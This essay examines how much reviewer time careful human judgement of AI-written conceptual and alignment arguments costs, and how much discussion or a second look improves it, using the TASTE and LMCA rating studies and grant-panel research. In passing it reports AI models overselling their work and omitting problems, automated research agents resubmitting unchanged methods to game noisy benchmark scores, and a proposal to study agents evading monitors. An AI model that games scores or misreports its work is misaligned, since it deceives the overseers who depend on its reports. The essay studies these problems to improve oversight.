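# The Cost of Careful Human Review of AI-Written Philosophical and Alignment Arguments

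## Conceptual research by AI and the human review it calls for

Conceptual research is work on questions that nobody can settle by measuring or computing an answer. Philosophy is the oldest example. Much of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, is also conceptual because researchers often have to reason about systems that do not exist yet. Language models now write fluent arguments in both fields within minutes, but anyone who wants to rely on one still needs an expert to take the time to check whether it holds.

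Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, define a conceptual question by two properties. First, it has no ground truth that anyone can realistically reach and no generally accepted method for resolving it. Second, people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. The second property excludes questions like what Julius Caesar dreamt on a given night, where the answer can't be checked and there is nothing to argue about.

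In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a case from ethics and a case from alignment. The ethical case is whether experimenters may use pigs for medical research. Two people can agree on every fact about what pigs feel and what the experiment will yield, and still disagree about this. The alignment case is what counts as manipulation when an AI system can predict how its listener will react. Suppose the system foresees that the listener will answer yes to one phrasing of a question and no to another. Somebody has to judge which phrasing respects the listener, and asking the listener doesn't help, because that question would also need a phrasing.

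Many hard questions fall outside the definition. Cooper and colleagues give the example of whether a certain chemical causes cancer, since everyone knows roughly what evidence would answer it. Many real topics include both conceptual and other questions. The study of voting rules, for example, includes the mathematical question of whether a set of conditions is self-contradictory and the conceptual question of whether a good voting rule ought to meet those conditions.

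In an earlier essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith draws nearly the same distinction based on how people evaluate the work. In some domains they watch a number go up. In what he calls normal science, they run experiments, argue about the interpretation, and run more experiments. In conceptual research, they think and argue until they reach a view, with no later result to correct it. He calls the human record in conceptual research "pretty weak", pointing to how long disagreements persist in philosophy and politics. Conceptual questions can also become partly testable. Deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training for the sake of other goals, was a purely theoretical topic until models became capable enough for researchers to test parts of it. But if someone has to decide this month and a test won't be possible for three years, the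 question counts as conceptual for that decision.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction taken from a 2024 essay by the alignment researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

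A machine can check crisp work because the check does not depend on anyone's view of the subject. A proof assistant is a program that goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It can do this even for a theorem that no human understands. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the ones the programmer wanted. The tests may miss a case, and a person has to judge whether a formal statement captures the intended idea. But running either check takes almost no human attention, and anyone can repeat it.

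An argument in philosophy or alignment theory is much harder to check by machine. It uses ordinary words whose meaning can shift from one sentence to the next, and it often relies on unstated premises. If someone translated the argument into formal logic, a proof assistant could show that the conclusion follows from the premises as translated. A reviewer would still have to decide whether the translation is fair and whether to believe the premises, which is most of a reviewer's job.

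A task can be fuzzy and still be easy to review. Nobody can write down exact criteria for whether a photograph shows a bus, but people can tell correctly at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the British government's AI Security Institute, focus on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. One of their examples is deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to the safety of a different, more advanced one.

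### A short argument that reads well and fails

Philosophers widely take David Hume to have argued that no "ought" follows from an "is", or, as Pigden puts it in *Hume on Is and Ought*, that one cannot get "moral or evaluative conclusions from non-moral or 'factual' premises". The dataset of Cooper and colleagues includes an argument that an "ought" can easily be derived from an "is". The argument uses characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels and goes roughly as follows.

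1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Premise 1 describes what someone believes, and premise 2 describes whether her beliefs are true. Both look like statements of fact. The conclusion is a moral obligation, and it must be true if both premises are. A proof assistant would accept the inference. On this argument, an "ought" does follow from an "is".

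The argument is flawed, but not because premise 1 contains an "ought", as one critique in the dataset claims. The word stands out, but the premise only reports a belief, and that report can be true even if Bertie has no obligation to anybody. Similarly, a historian can write that a king believed he ought to burn heretics without endorsing the burning.

The problem is in premise 2, although it contains no moral word. Some of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs concern what people should do, so the premise that everything she believes is true implies a sweeping moral rule that whenever she thinks someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. If premise 2 covered only her beliefs about matters of fact, the conclusion would no longer follow. A better critique in the dataset makes this point. The syllogism is valid, but the larger argument built on it is unsound because it depends on the false claim that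 both premises are purely descriptive.

Three raters scored the two critiques from 0 to 1. Overall, the objection to premise 1 received 0, 0 and 0.05, and the objection to premise 2 received 0.95, 1 and 1. We can see why a quick reading misjudges the pair from the scores on separate criteria. All three raters gave the objection to premise 1 full marks for clarity and for targeting a central part of the argument, and they found no padding in it. It scored slightly higher on clarity than the objection to premise 2. It scored low overall because it is wrong, which a reader sees only after asking whether premise 1 could be true in a world without obligations.

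Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from May 2025, did not get that far. It rated the bad objection 0.9 overall and wrote a confident assessment arguing that premise 1 smuggles in its "ought". Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset, and describe it as a fairly typical case of reaching a wrong verdict without much thinking. The model is now several generations old, so this is poor evidence about current systems. It still illustrates the mistake well, and a tired human could make the same one just as easily.

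Cooper and colleagues base their approach on the view that people disagree less when judging an argument than when judging the conclusion it supports, especially when they know what its author has already said. The raters therefore did not have to decide whether Hume was right. Similarly, supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree that an objection based on infinite amounts of happiness is serious in general but nearly irrelevant against an author who has restricted the theory to finite cases.

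The three raters' nearly identical scores show high inter-rater agreement, meaning that they independently reached the same judgement, but they could all be wrong. A defender of the Aunt Dahlia argument could reply that premise 2 has no moral content by itself, since it would have none if she had opinions only about cooks and racehorses. That reply probably fails, because premise 1 says that she does have a moral opinion, but a reviewer would have to think about it.

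### Discussion, reflection and incentives

In deliberative review, people judge an argument with at least one of three aids: discussion with other reviewers, extra time for reflection, or an incentive to judge well. These aids correct different faults.

Discussion helps reviewers notice what they would miss alone, especially other ways of reading the text. When Cooper and colleagues compared scores, the most common causes of large disagreements were different interpretations of the argument or the critique, and different views of how much detail a critique needs to count as a refutation. Discussion can also make people conform, so Cooper and colleagues told raters to change a score only for a reason about the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, used a similar stage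 in which experienced researchers discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores.

Slow reflection corrects errors made in haste. The reviewer spends longer on the first reading, or later reconsiders their own judgement without discussing it with anyone. This is enough for some errors. Cooper and colleagues traced many large disagreements about correctness to raters who had eyeballed what share of a critique's claims was true, and these disagreements were usually easy to resolve. Reflection is also enough in the Aunt Dahlia example, since a reader who goes back to premise 1 and asks what it asserts has everything needed to see the mistake.

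A reviewer who approves an unsound argument seldom hears about it again, and one who spends an afternoon finding the flaw may get nothing for it. Paying for good reviews is meant to encourage that effort, but conceptual research has no answer key for judging which reviews are good. Whoever sets the reward has to use a substitute, such as agreement with a later and more thorough panel, and reviewers may then learn to predict the panel's verdict instead of examining the argument.

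Bowkis and colleagues discuss measures of this sort, including structured deliberation and better training for judges, and expect them to improve human judgement, but not enough. If they are right, deliberative review can catch more errors but may still miss the ones that matter. All three aids also draw on the same expert hours, including incentives, which pay for more careful work.

### Why volume matters

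The leading plans for alignment research assume that arguments will arrive too quickly for a research group to give each one a long discussion and a second look. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from his time at OpenAI, Leike said the aim was to train a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence. He wanted to offload as many of the team's research tasks as possible. Carlsmith favours such a plan for its speed. If AI labour accelerates the development of more capable systems while safety work depends on "slow, scarce humans", the humans will probably run out of time.

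Bowkis and colleagues sketch such a programme, in which each generation of AI agents works with human researchers on aligning the next. The research produces an overall safety assessment, a combined estimate of how likely the next system is to be safe. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys that system and sets it to work on its own successor. Early on, people choose the research directions and put the assessment together. Later, the agents propose new lines of research and draft more of the assessment, while people act rather like a funding body reading reports from its grantees. Many of those reports would contain conceptual arguments, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that pressure to review them quickly would make reviewers miss more.

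Leike is less worried about this. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he moved to Anthropic, he reports that Claude already writes almost all of the alignment team's research code, but concedes that the team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. He thinks the plan can still work because much alignment work has measurable results, and decisions that depend on research taste take up only a small fraction of the team's time. He also expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, because alignment is their own field.

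The point about time is weaker than it looks, because a task that takes a small fraction of a researcher's week today could fill most of it once machines do everything else and produce far more work to judge. On the point about understanding, Carlsmith observes that human experts already disagree about which alignment research is good. He adds that reviewers usually have some evidence that a colleague was honestly trying to get a paper right, and that such evidence is harder to get with an AI system. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes models that oversell their work and leave out problems, mostly on harder and larger tasks. A reviewer who cannot rely on the author's good faith has to rely more on the text itself, which takes longer.

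So far, automation has gone furthest where results are measurable. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well agents choose experiments, notes that agents can now carry out much of the empirical workflow, from literature search to written report. It also cites a risk assessment of agents inside four leading AI companies, in which the evaluator METR saw no sign that any of the four let agents decide what to research or how to spend the budget.

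The clearest demonstration is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single processor, and sent it to a separate program for scoring on several public benchmarks. The agent then read the results and tried again. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

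For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150. Chen and colleagues point out that the contest was uneven, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and each winning agent method had the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. They limit their conclusions to alignment problems that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

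The agents produced 1,601 methods, and nobody had to read them all to find the good ones because the benchmarks ranked them. Other AI systems checked the code against the rules and scanned the records for cheating. They found 39 cases, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. People had already made the fuzzy judgements when they chose the failures and decided which benchmarks fairly measured qualities such as deception. If the agents had written 1,601 arguments about what deception is, no scoring program could have ranked them by soundness, and people would have had to read them all to find the good ones.

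## What one deliberated judgement costs and how much it improves

Two research projects recorded both the hours experts spent judging this kind of work and the effect of discussion on their judgements. One is TASTE, in which AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by an AI model. The other is the dataset of rated arguments that contains the Aunt Dahlia example. Their figures suggest that one deliberated judgement takes between forty minutes and a little over two reviewer-hours, where a reviewer-hour is one hour of one qualified person's reviewing time. It is less clear how much that time improves the judgement.

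### Forty minutes per proposal

The proposals in TASTE are plans for experiments, but a reviewer who judges one before it has been run has to rely mostly on argument. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write them in answer to 45 questions that a safety researcher might ask, and kept three proposals of roughly 280 words for each question. One would test whether an AI agent gets better at evading the software that monitors it when it can observe side effects of the monitoring, such as delays. The experiment would compare attacks by a model that knows only the monitor's specification with attacks by a model that has also seen records of its own earlier runs. A reviewer has to judge whether the answer would matter, whether it is already known, and whether this comparison would provide it.

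Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience rated the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1, a typical idea from a language model, to 5, an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher. They also reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. The four then split into two pairs for the discussion and revised their scores afterwards.

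The schedule allowed 90 minutes for rating five questions alone and 60 minutes for discussing them. The 45 questions made nine batches of five, so the review took 4 reviewers × 9 batches × 2.5 hours, or 90 reviewer-hours. That is 40 minutes for each of the 135 proposals. Each reviewer spent about ten minutes on a proposal, six alone and four in discussion. At $150 an hour, the rate researchers earned in the contest Chen and colleagues ran, judging a proposal would cost $100. This excludes the time for learning the scoring rules and arranging the meetings.

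### What discussion did to agreement

Baig and colleagues tested whether a reviewer's preferences between proposals matched those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not been part of the same conversation. They counted a reviewer as preferring one proposal to another if the reviewer scored it at least a point higher overall. Reviewers who scored at random would agree about half the time. The results for proposals written for the same question were as follows.

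| Reviewer's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion | Comparisons after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% | 114 |
| Medium | 49% | 42% | 174 |
| Strong | 59% | 68% | 65 |
| All | 53% | 49% | 353 |

Agreement across all judgements went from 53% before discussion to 49% after it. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of improvement. The project's summary gives a rise from 53% to 68%, but the 68% covers only the judgements after discussion in which the reviewer reported strong confidence.

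If we count only strong-confidence judgements at both stages, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, a gain of nine points rather than fifteen. Without ties, the figure after discussion rests on only 58 comparisons, and one researcher made 30 of them. That researcher agreed with the other pair 62% of the time, hardly above the 59% for all of their solo judgements. Even if we treat the comparisons as independent, which is generous, the standard error of the gain is also about nine points.

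A larger comparison gives some support to the gain. Because the scores use a common scale, Baig and colleagues could also compare proposals written for different questions. Agreement on strong-confidence judgements rose from 54% before discussion to 64% after it. For weak and medium confidence it stayed at 49% and 51%. Across all three groups, weighted by size, agreement was about 50% before discussion and 51% after. The 830 strong-confidence comparisons after discussion reuse the same proposals and scores many times, so they are much weaker evidence than 830 independent comparisons would be.

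Discussion may mainly have helped reviewers learn which of their judgements deserved confidence. Before it, reviewers who felt sure were barely more likely to agree with the other pair than those who did not. Afterwards, the sure reviewers agreed noticeably more often. Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging scores would have the same effect. Averaging each strong-confidence score from before the discussion with the partner's score gave 57% agreement. They conclude that discussion adds something averaging does not, though the test used only 44 comparisons.

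Keeping only the judgements that carry strong confidence raises the reviewer time per judgement. After discussion, only 65 of 353 comparisons (18%) met that standard, so the 90 reviewer-hours work out to 83 minutes for each one kept. Anyone building a test for AI models can discard the rest, because a test needs only some questions with dependable answers, but someone who has to approve or reject a particular argument must still decide when the reviewers report medium confidence. In that case, the discussion has not made the reviewers' verdict any easier to rely on.

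The final benchmark uses a stricter filter, which keeps only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident reviewer scored at least two points apart and limits how often any one proposal appears. This leaves 92 pairs, drawn from 50 of the 135 proposals. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice in 77% of the pairs that allowed a comparison, and the best AI judge tested reached 60%. Baig and colleagues report in their summary that a more usual measure, which needs another researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. Removing the four proposals that appear most often lowers the human figure to about 70%. The human figures all measure agreement on cases chosen for being clear, unlike the 49%, which covers whatever the experts were given.

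Reviewers in other fields also disagree a lot. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. They tested whether agreement depended on factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Several of these had statistically detectable effects, but most were small. A review team is therefore unlikely to fix the problem just by choosing its members more carefully.

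### A second look and a long meeting

The dataset of rated arguments better shows what happens when reviewers take more time. Raters score each critique on seven criteria, and Cooper and colleagues report that one rating of a short item takes 5 to 15 minutes on average. When two raters' scores differ widely, they discuss the item and may add a revised score, but the original stays on record.

A more thorough test of the ratings' reliability used a random set of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, a fifth rated 43 and a sixth rated 23, for a total of 274 ratings. Nobody saw anyone else's scores at this stage. The raters then discussed their differences and revised their scores, which took 7 to 8 hours across two meetings and some further time in writing.

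At 5 to 15 minutes each, the 274 ratings took between 23 and 69 hours. If all six raters attended both meetings, discussion took another 42 to 48 hours, or about 50 minutes per critique. The total is then 1.25 to 2.25 reviewer-hours per critique. With only four people in the meetings, the lower end would be about an hour. These estimates are low because they leave out the written discussion and because some of the positions were long.

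Cooper and colleagues measured the effect using a distance between two sets of scores, where 0 means the scores are identical. The gap in overall score has half the weight. The gap in how far the critique refutes the position, calculated as its strength times the centrality of the claims it attacks, has a fifth. Clarity and correctness have a tenth each, and the remaining tenth is split between padding and whether the critique sticks to a single issue. The two raters who disagreed most about one critique gave it overall scores of 0.35 and 0.78, and the distance between their full sets of scores was 0.40.

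Emery Cooper, who rated nearly the whole dataset, reviewed most of her test-set ratings before any discussion. Her review reduced their average distance from the group's final average from 0.123 to 0.077. After all the meetings, the group's final scores were between 0.058 and 0.069 from the same average. Discussion can therefore have brought her at most about 0.02 closer, compared with 0.046 from her own review. On these figures, between 70% and 85% of her total movement came before discussion.

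Nobody recorded how long the second look took. If it took as long as the first rating, that was 5 to 15 minutes per critique, less than a third of the time the meetings took. The second look therefore seems to be a good use of time, though there are several reasons for caution.

- Cooper had given many of her first ratings under older versions of the scoring rules. Part of the improvement may come from applying the current rules.
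- She could see the scores of the best AI judges while rechecking. Her impression was that they helped little compared with the rechecking itself.
- Her own final scores are part of the average, and her arguments in the meetings may have moved the others towards her.
- She was one person with hundreds of ratings behind her. A newcomer might not know what to look for the second time.

The meetings also helped the other raters, which the comparison leaves out. Across the group, first scores were between 0.081 and 0.127 from the final average, and everyone ended at 0.069 or closer. Some of them might have moved most of that distance by rereading too, but nobody tried it.

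The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has since grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Although the project's whole purpose was to collect careful judgements of arguments, it could put only about 50 of the critiques, or one in thirty, through the long meetings. Most of the rest have a single rating.

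### Why the reviewers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions between pairs of researchers and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of them, both found the text confusing in 6%, and one didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. Another 5% came from uncertainty about how far a proposal answered its question. Together these make up 37% of the disagreements, and more careful reading, clearer writing or a literature search could settle most of these.

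The larger share of the disagreements was about substance. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts not yet established, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. The remaining 19% had other causes.

One pair, for example, disagreed about a plan to check whether jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training, leave detectable traces in its behaviour. One researcher liked it as a simple first step that later work could build on. The other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different proposal. Both understood the text and each other's reasons. They agreed to disagree and hardly changed their rankings. More hours of discussion would probably not have changed that.

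Among the rated arguments, differences of interpretation were the hardest to resolve. Some critiques are so vague that a knowledgeable reader can find a good objection in them that the author may not have meant. Cooper and colleagues found this especially often in critiques written by language models, which sometimes contain a correct point, seemingly by accident, followed by a sentence that shows a misunderstanding of it. Raters differed on how much credit to give. Under the scoring rules, they should read texts fairly literally and judge a critique mainly by how well it works against the plausible reading of the position that is least favorable to the critique, but they still have to decide which readings are plausible.

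Raters also have to decide how much background knowledge to assume. One position in the dataset holds that choosing a deaf embryo in fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique relies on the person-affecting view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. The deaf child would not otherwise have existed, so nobody is worse off. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers know several serious objections to it. A rater who judges the critique by its initial appeal will score it higher than a rater who takes those objections into account.

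The meetings brought the vast majority of large disagreements down to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. Three remained.

- In one, the raters read the text differently and continued to find each other's readings implausible.
- Another concerned the claim that lack of money does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only one of them unfree to walk. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each rater found the comparison.
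- The last was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households. The critique says that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. Anyone who proposes forced relocation has presumably thought of this objection already, and the raters disagreed about how much that should count against it.

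Raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true could still agree closely on how strong the critique was. This supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. But in the case about freedom, what people found intuitive probably depended on what they already believed, which makes it hard to judge the argument separately from its conclusion. Scores in the middle of the scale are also imprecise. When two raters' scores there differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes could not find a concrete reason for the difference.

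### Agreement is not truth

Both projects had to measure whether reviewers agreed instead of whether they were right. Suppose two reviewers each choose between a sound argument and an unsound one, and each is right with probability *p*, independently of the other. The probability that they agree, either because both are right or because both are wrong, is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 68% whether each reviewer is right 80% of the time or only 20% of the time, so the agreement rate can't be used to tell good reviewers from those who are reliably fooled.

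The common assumption that experts do better than chance would rule out the 20% case, but it needs some defence for conceptual arguments. An unsound argument often reaches a reviewer because it reads well, and a flaw that is easy to miss will get past many reviewers in the same way. Their errors are then correlated, so agreement can be high when all of them are wrong. Shared training makes this worse. The TASTE researchers came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, and the people who rated the arguments were a small group of colleagues. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have given different results.

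Raters may also converge in discussion because they feel pressure to conform. If five of six raters adopted the opinion of the most persuasive one, every distance from the final average would fall to zero, even if the scores were no better. Raters were told to change a score only for a reason about the argument, but nobody can check how well this instruction prevented conformity. The fall in distance during the meetings is therefore weak evidence that the scores improved. TASTE has a stronger design here because it compares each reviewer with people who took part in a different conversation. On that test, discussion did not improve agreement across all judgements taken together.

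Research on grant panels has found a similar pattern. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of European research grants, earlier studies of larger panels found that discussion reduced disagreement among raters without making the final score more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion changes the funding decision for only 10% to 13% of proposals. AI judges can show the same problem. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes edits to scoring instructions that brought AI judges closer to each other but no closer to human raters.

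Still, some reviewers must have moved closer to the truth in these discussions. A reviewer who discovers that they misread a proposal, or learns of an earlier paper that already answers its question, has corrected an error. An experiment may eventually settle disagreements about how a technique will perform. It is much less clear what it would mean to be right about how to weigh novelty against importance, so two reviewers who come to share a weighting may agree on a score without judging the proposal any better.

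Disagreement among experts also limits how well anyone can score against them. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, a model's LMCA score measures how closely its overall ratings correlate with the experts' average. Perfect correlation would score 100, but Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible judge would get only about 85 because the human ratings contain noise. When a reviewer disagrees with the panel, the score can't show whether the reviewer made a mistake or noticed one.

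### Whether ten minutes is enough

The TASTE reviewers had about six minutes alone with each proposal. In that time they had to read it, think about what good work in the area would look like, recall the relevant literature and decide on three scores. Each proposed project would occupy two people for four months. The reviewers sometimes judged work outside their own specialism, although they could skip a question if they felt they had no useful opinion. Near-chance agreement under these conditions is weak evidence of how well the same people could judge a proposal if they had an afternoon.

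Baig and colleagues suspect that short reviews hide differences in quality. In a separate exercise, they asked researchers to compare longer proposals of about 500 words, some written by people and some by models, without discussion or confidence ratings. Agreement was around 50%, and neither kind of proposal won more often. They attributed these results mostly to noise and concluded that the reviewers would have needed both more time and a discussion.

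Baig and colleagues also entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from 40, in a real selection round for a research fellowship, without telling the selectors. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that a model had written either. With only two proposals, this evidence is anecdotal. They conclude that, with some human selection, models can produce proposals that researchers with up to 30 minutes for review find comparable to human-written ones. They attribute this partly to the quality of the proposals and partly to the limits of review under time pressure.

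Cooper's second look is the best evidence that extra time helps, but it also took only minutes. No reviewer in either project had a whole day for one argument, and neither project tested whether rewarding accuracy would make reviewers more careful. The TASTE researchers received professional rates regardless of how well they judged. More time would surely reduce misreadings and gaps in knowledge of earlier work, but it might do little to resolve the 44% of disagreements that came from different expectations and priorities.

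The table below shows the costs and results of both projects. They used different measures, so their gains cannot be compared directly. Higher agreement or lower distance means improvement.

| Procedure | Cost in reviewer time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues: four people rate alone | 24 minutes per proposal | 53% agreement |
| The same, then discuss in pairs | 40 minutes per proposal | 49% agreement |
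| The same, keeping only strong-confidence judgements | 83 minutes per comparison kept | 68% agreement, with 18% of comparisons kept |
| Cooper and colleagues: one person rates alone | 5 to 15 minutes per short critique | Distance of 0.123 from the final average |
| The same person takes a second look | Not recorded; perhaps another 5 to 15 minutes | Distance of 0.077 |
| Up to six people rate alone, then meet for 7 to 8 hours | About 75 to 135 minutes per critique | Distance of 0.058 to 0.069 |

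## When to use discussion, a second look or payment

One reviewer-hour is enough for at least four second looks at a short argument, but for discussing only about one argument in a long meeting like those Cooper and colleagues held. Whether a meeting is worth the extra time depends mostly on whether a reviewer who has found a flaw can show it to the others. If so, one reviewer can correct everyone's verdict within minutes. If reviewers can only report how convincing a premise feels, a meeting will probably make them agree more without making them right more often. Money can buy more hours of either kind of review, but it improves reviewers' judgement only if there is something better than opinion to reward.

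### Flaws that people recognise once they hear them

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin distinguished intellective tasks, which have an answer that someone can demonstrate to be correct, from judgemental tasks, which call for a verdict about value or plausibility that nobody can demonstrate. Most tasks fall between the two. In Laughlin's account, an answer is demonstrable only if the group shares a system of ideas for judging answers and has enough information to reach one. Members who are wrong must also know enough to recognise the right answer when they hear it, and a member who is right must have the ability, time and will to explain it.

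The Wason selection task is a standard example of a problem whose answer people seldom find alone but rarely dispute once someone explains it. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards you have to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The right answer is A and 7, but many people choose A and 4. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

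Groups do far better than individuals. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% of participants solved the task when they discussed it in small groups. Maciejovsky and Budescu found a smaller but still large effect in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (2007), where individuals got 9% of answers correct and groups got 50%.

Reviewing a philosophical argument usually involves both kinds of task. The hidden moral rule in the Aunt Dahlia argument is close to a Wason answer, because anyone who hears about it can check it against the text. The same goes for a word that changes its meaning halfway through, a case that contradicts a general claim, or an earlier paper that already makes the point. But nobody could demonstrate to the raters who disagreed about freedom and missing legs how much that comparison ought to move them, because they had the same text and information but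 no agreed way of turning these into a number.

Whether a flaw can be demonstrated also depends on who is discussing it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people online to judge statements about little-known scientific developments, such as the safety of mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each question had a correct answer, but the participants were not experts and could not prove it to each other. They chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements, and then chose again.

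Some participants then discussed the question in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Reading the debate had raised their accuracy from 52% to 63%, although a rise of that size could be chance. After the discussion, accuracy was 62%. Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups would have decided by majority vote without talking, and these votes were right 62.5% of the time. The gain from voting comes from reading the debate and from a low starting point of 43%, although Carro and colleagues describe voting as the method with the largest gains. A vote ended at about the same accuracy as a discussion and took less time, which is more useful for an organiser to know.

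Participants' confidence also helped indicate whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of judgements were that confident, but asking for a confidence rating takes seconds and can help decide which arguments should go on to a procedure that takes more time or money.

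### One large group or several small ones

Discussion can also help with quantities that people can only estimate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a public event eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Everyone first answered alone, with 20 seconds for each question. Groups of five then discussed four of the questions, with a minute to agree on each answer, and afterwards everyone answered all eight again alone.

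The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. The groups also took less human time. Their 20 members spent 80 seconds each on a question, or about 27 minutes in total, while 1,400 people at 20 seconds each spent nearly eight hours. More individual answers could not close the gap because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If people tend to guess too low, their average will be too low as well. The groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first guesses, and none of seven simple rules for combining those guesses matched the groups' accuracy. When Navajas and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

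But the advantage appeared only with several groups. One group's answer was no better than the average of five independent first guesses, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups. A single group can therefore settle confidently on a poor answer, and only a comparison with other groups will reveal it.

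A little algebra shows how much independence is worth. Suppose each of *n* reviewers gives a score whose error has variance σ², and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

If five reviewers make independent errors, ρ is 0 and the average of their scores has a fifth of one reviewer's error variance. If discussion has aligned them so that ρ is 0.8, the average has 84% of that variance. That makes it little more accurate than one reviewer's score, unless the discussion also made each score more accurate. Navajas and colleagues found this effect in their data. When they averaged the same number of revised answers, the error was 26% lower if each answer came from a different group than if the answers came from whole groups.

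For an organiser with six reviewers, this favours two separate groups of three over one group of six. The total reviewer time is the same if the meetings are equally long, and a disagreement between the groups shows that the verdict depended on who was in each group. The evidence comes from numerical trivia, where somebody may remember a useful fact and nobody has a theory to defend, so the size of the benefit may be different in philosophy. The algebra still applies, because it assumes only that reviewers' errors become more alike when they talk.

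### What grant panels gain by meeting

Grant applications are closer to conceptual arguments than questions about the Eiffel Tower are. Reviewers have to judge without an answer key whether proposed work would be important and sound. In *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) asked experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to judge the same pool of 25 cancer research applications in four separate panels. Three members of a panel read each application beforehand and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. Each panel then discussed only the half with the best scores, for about 15 minutes per application.

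Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level. After discussion, the alpha of the assigned reviewers rose from 0.09 to 0.55 within panels but fell from 0.23 to 0.10 between panels. Someone who watched only one panel would have thought the meeting was a success, because the fall is visible only when panels are compared.

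The recordings show how this can happen. One application entered two of the panels with the same average score of 3.0. In one panel it kept that score. In the other, the three reviewers had already moved to 4 when the chair remarked that this was still a very good score for work with such serious problems. One reviewer changed to 5 and the other two followed immediately, though nobody had found a new flaw. The two panels had reached different understandings of what a 4 means. Pier and colleagues found 71 passages of similar talk about scores across the four meetings.

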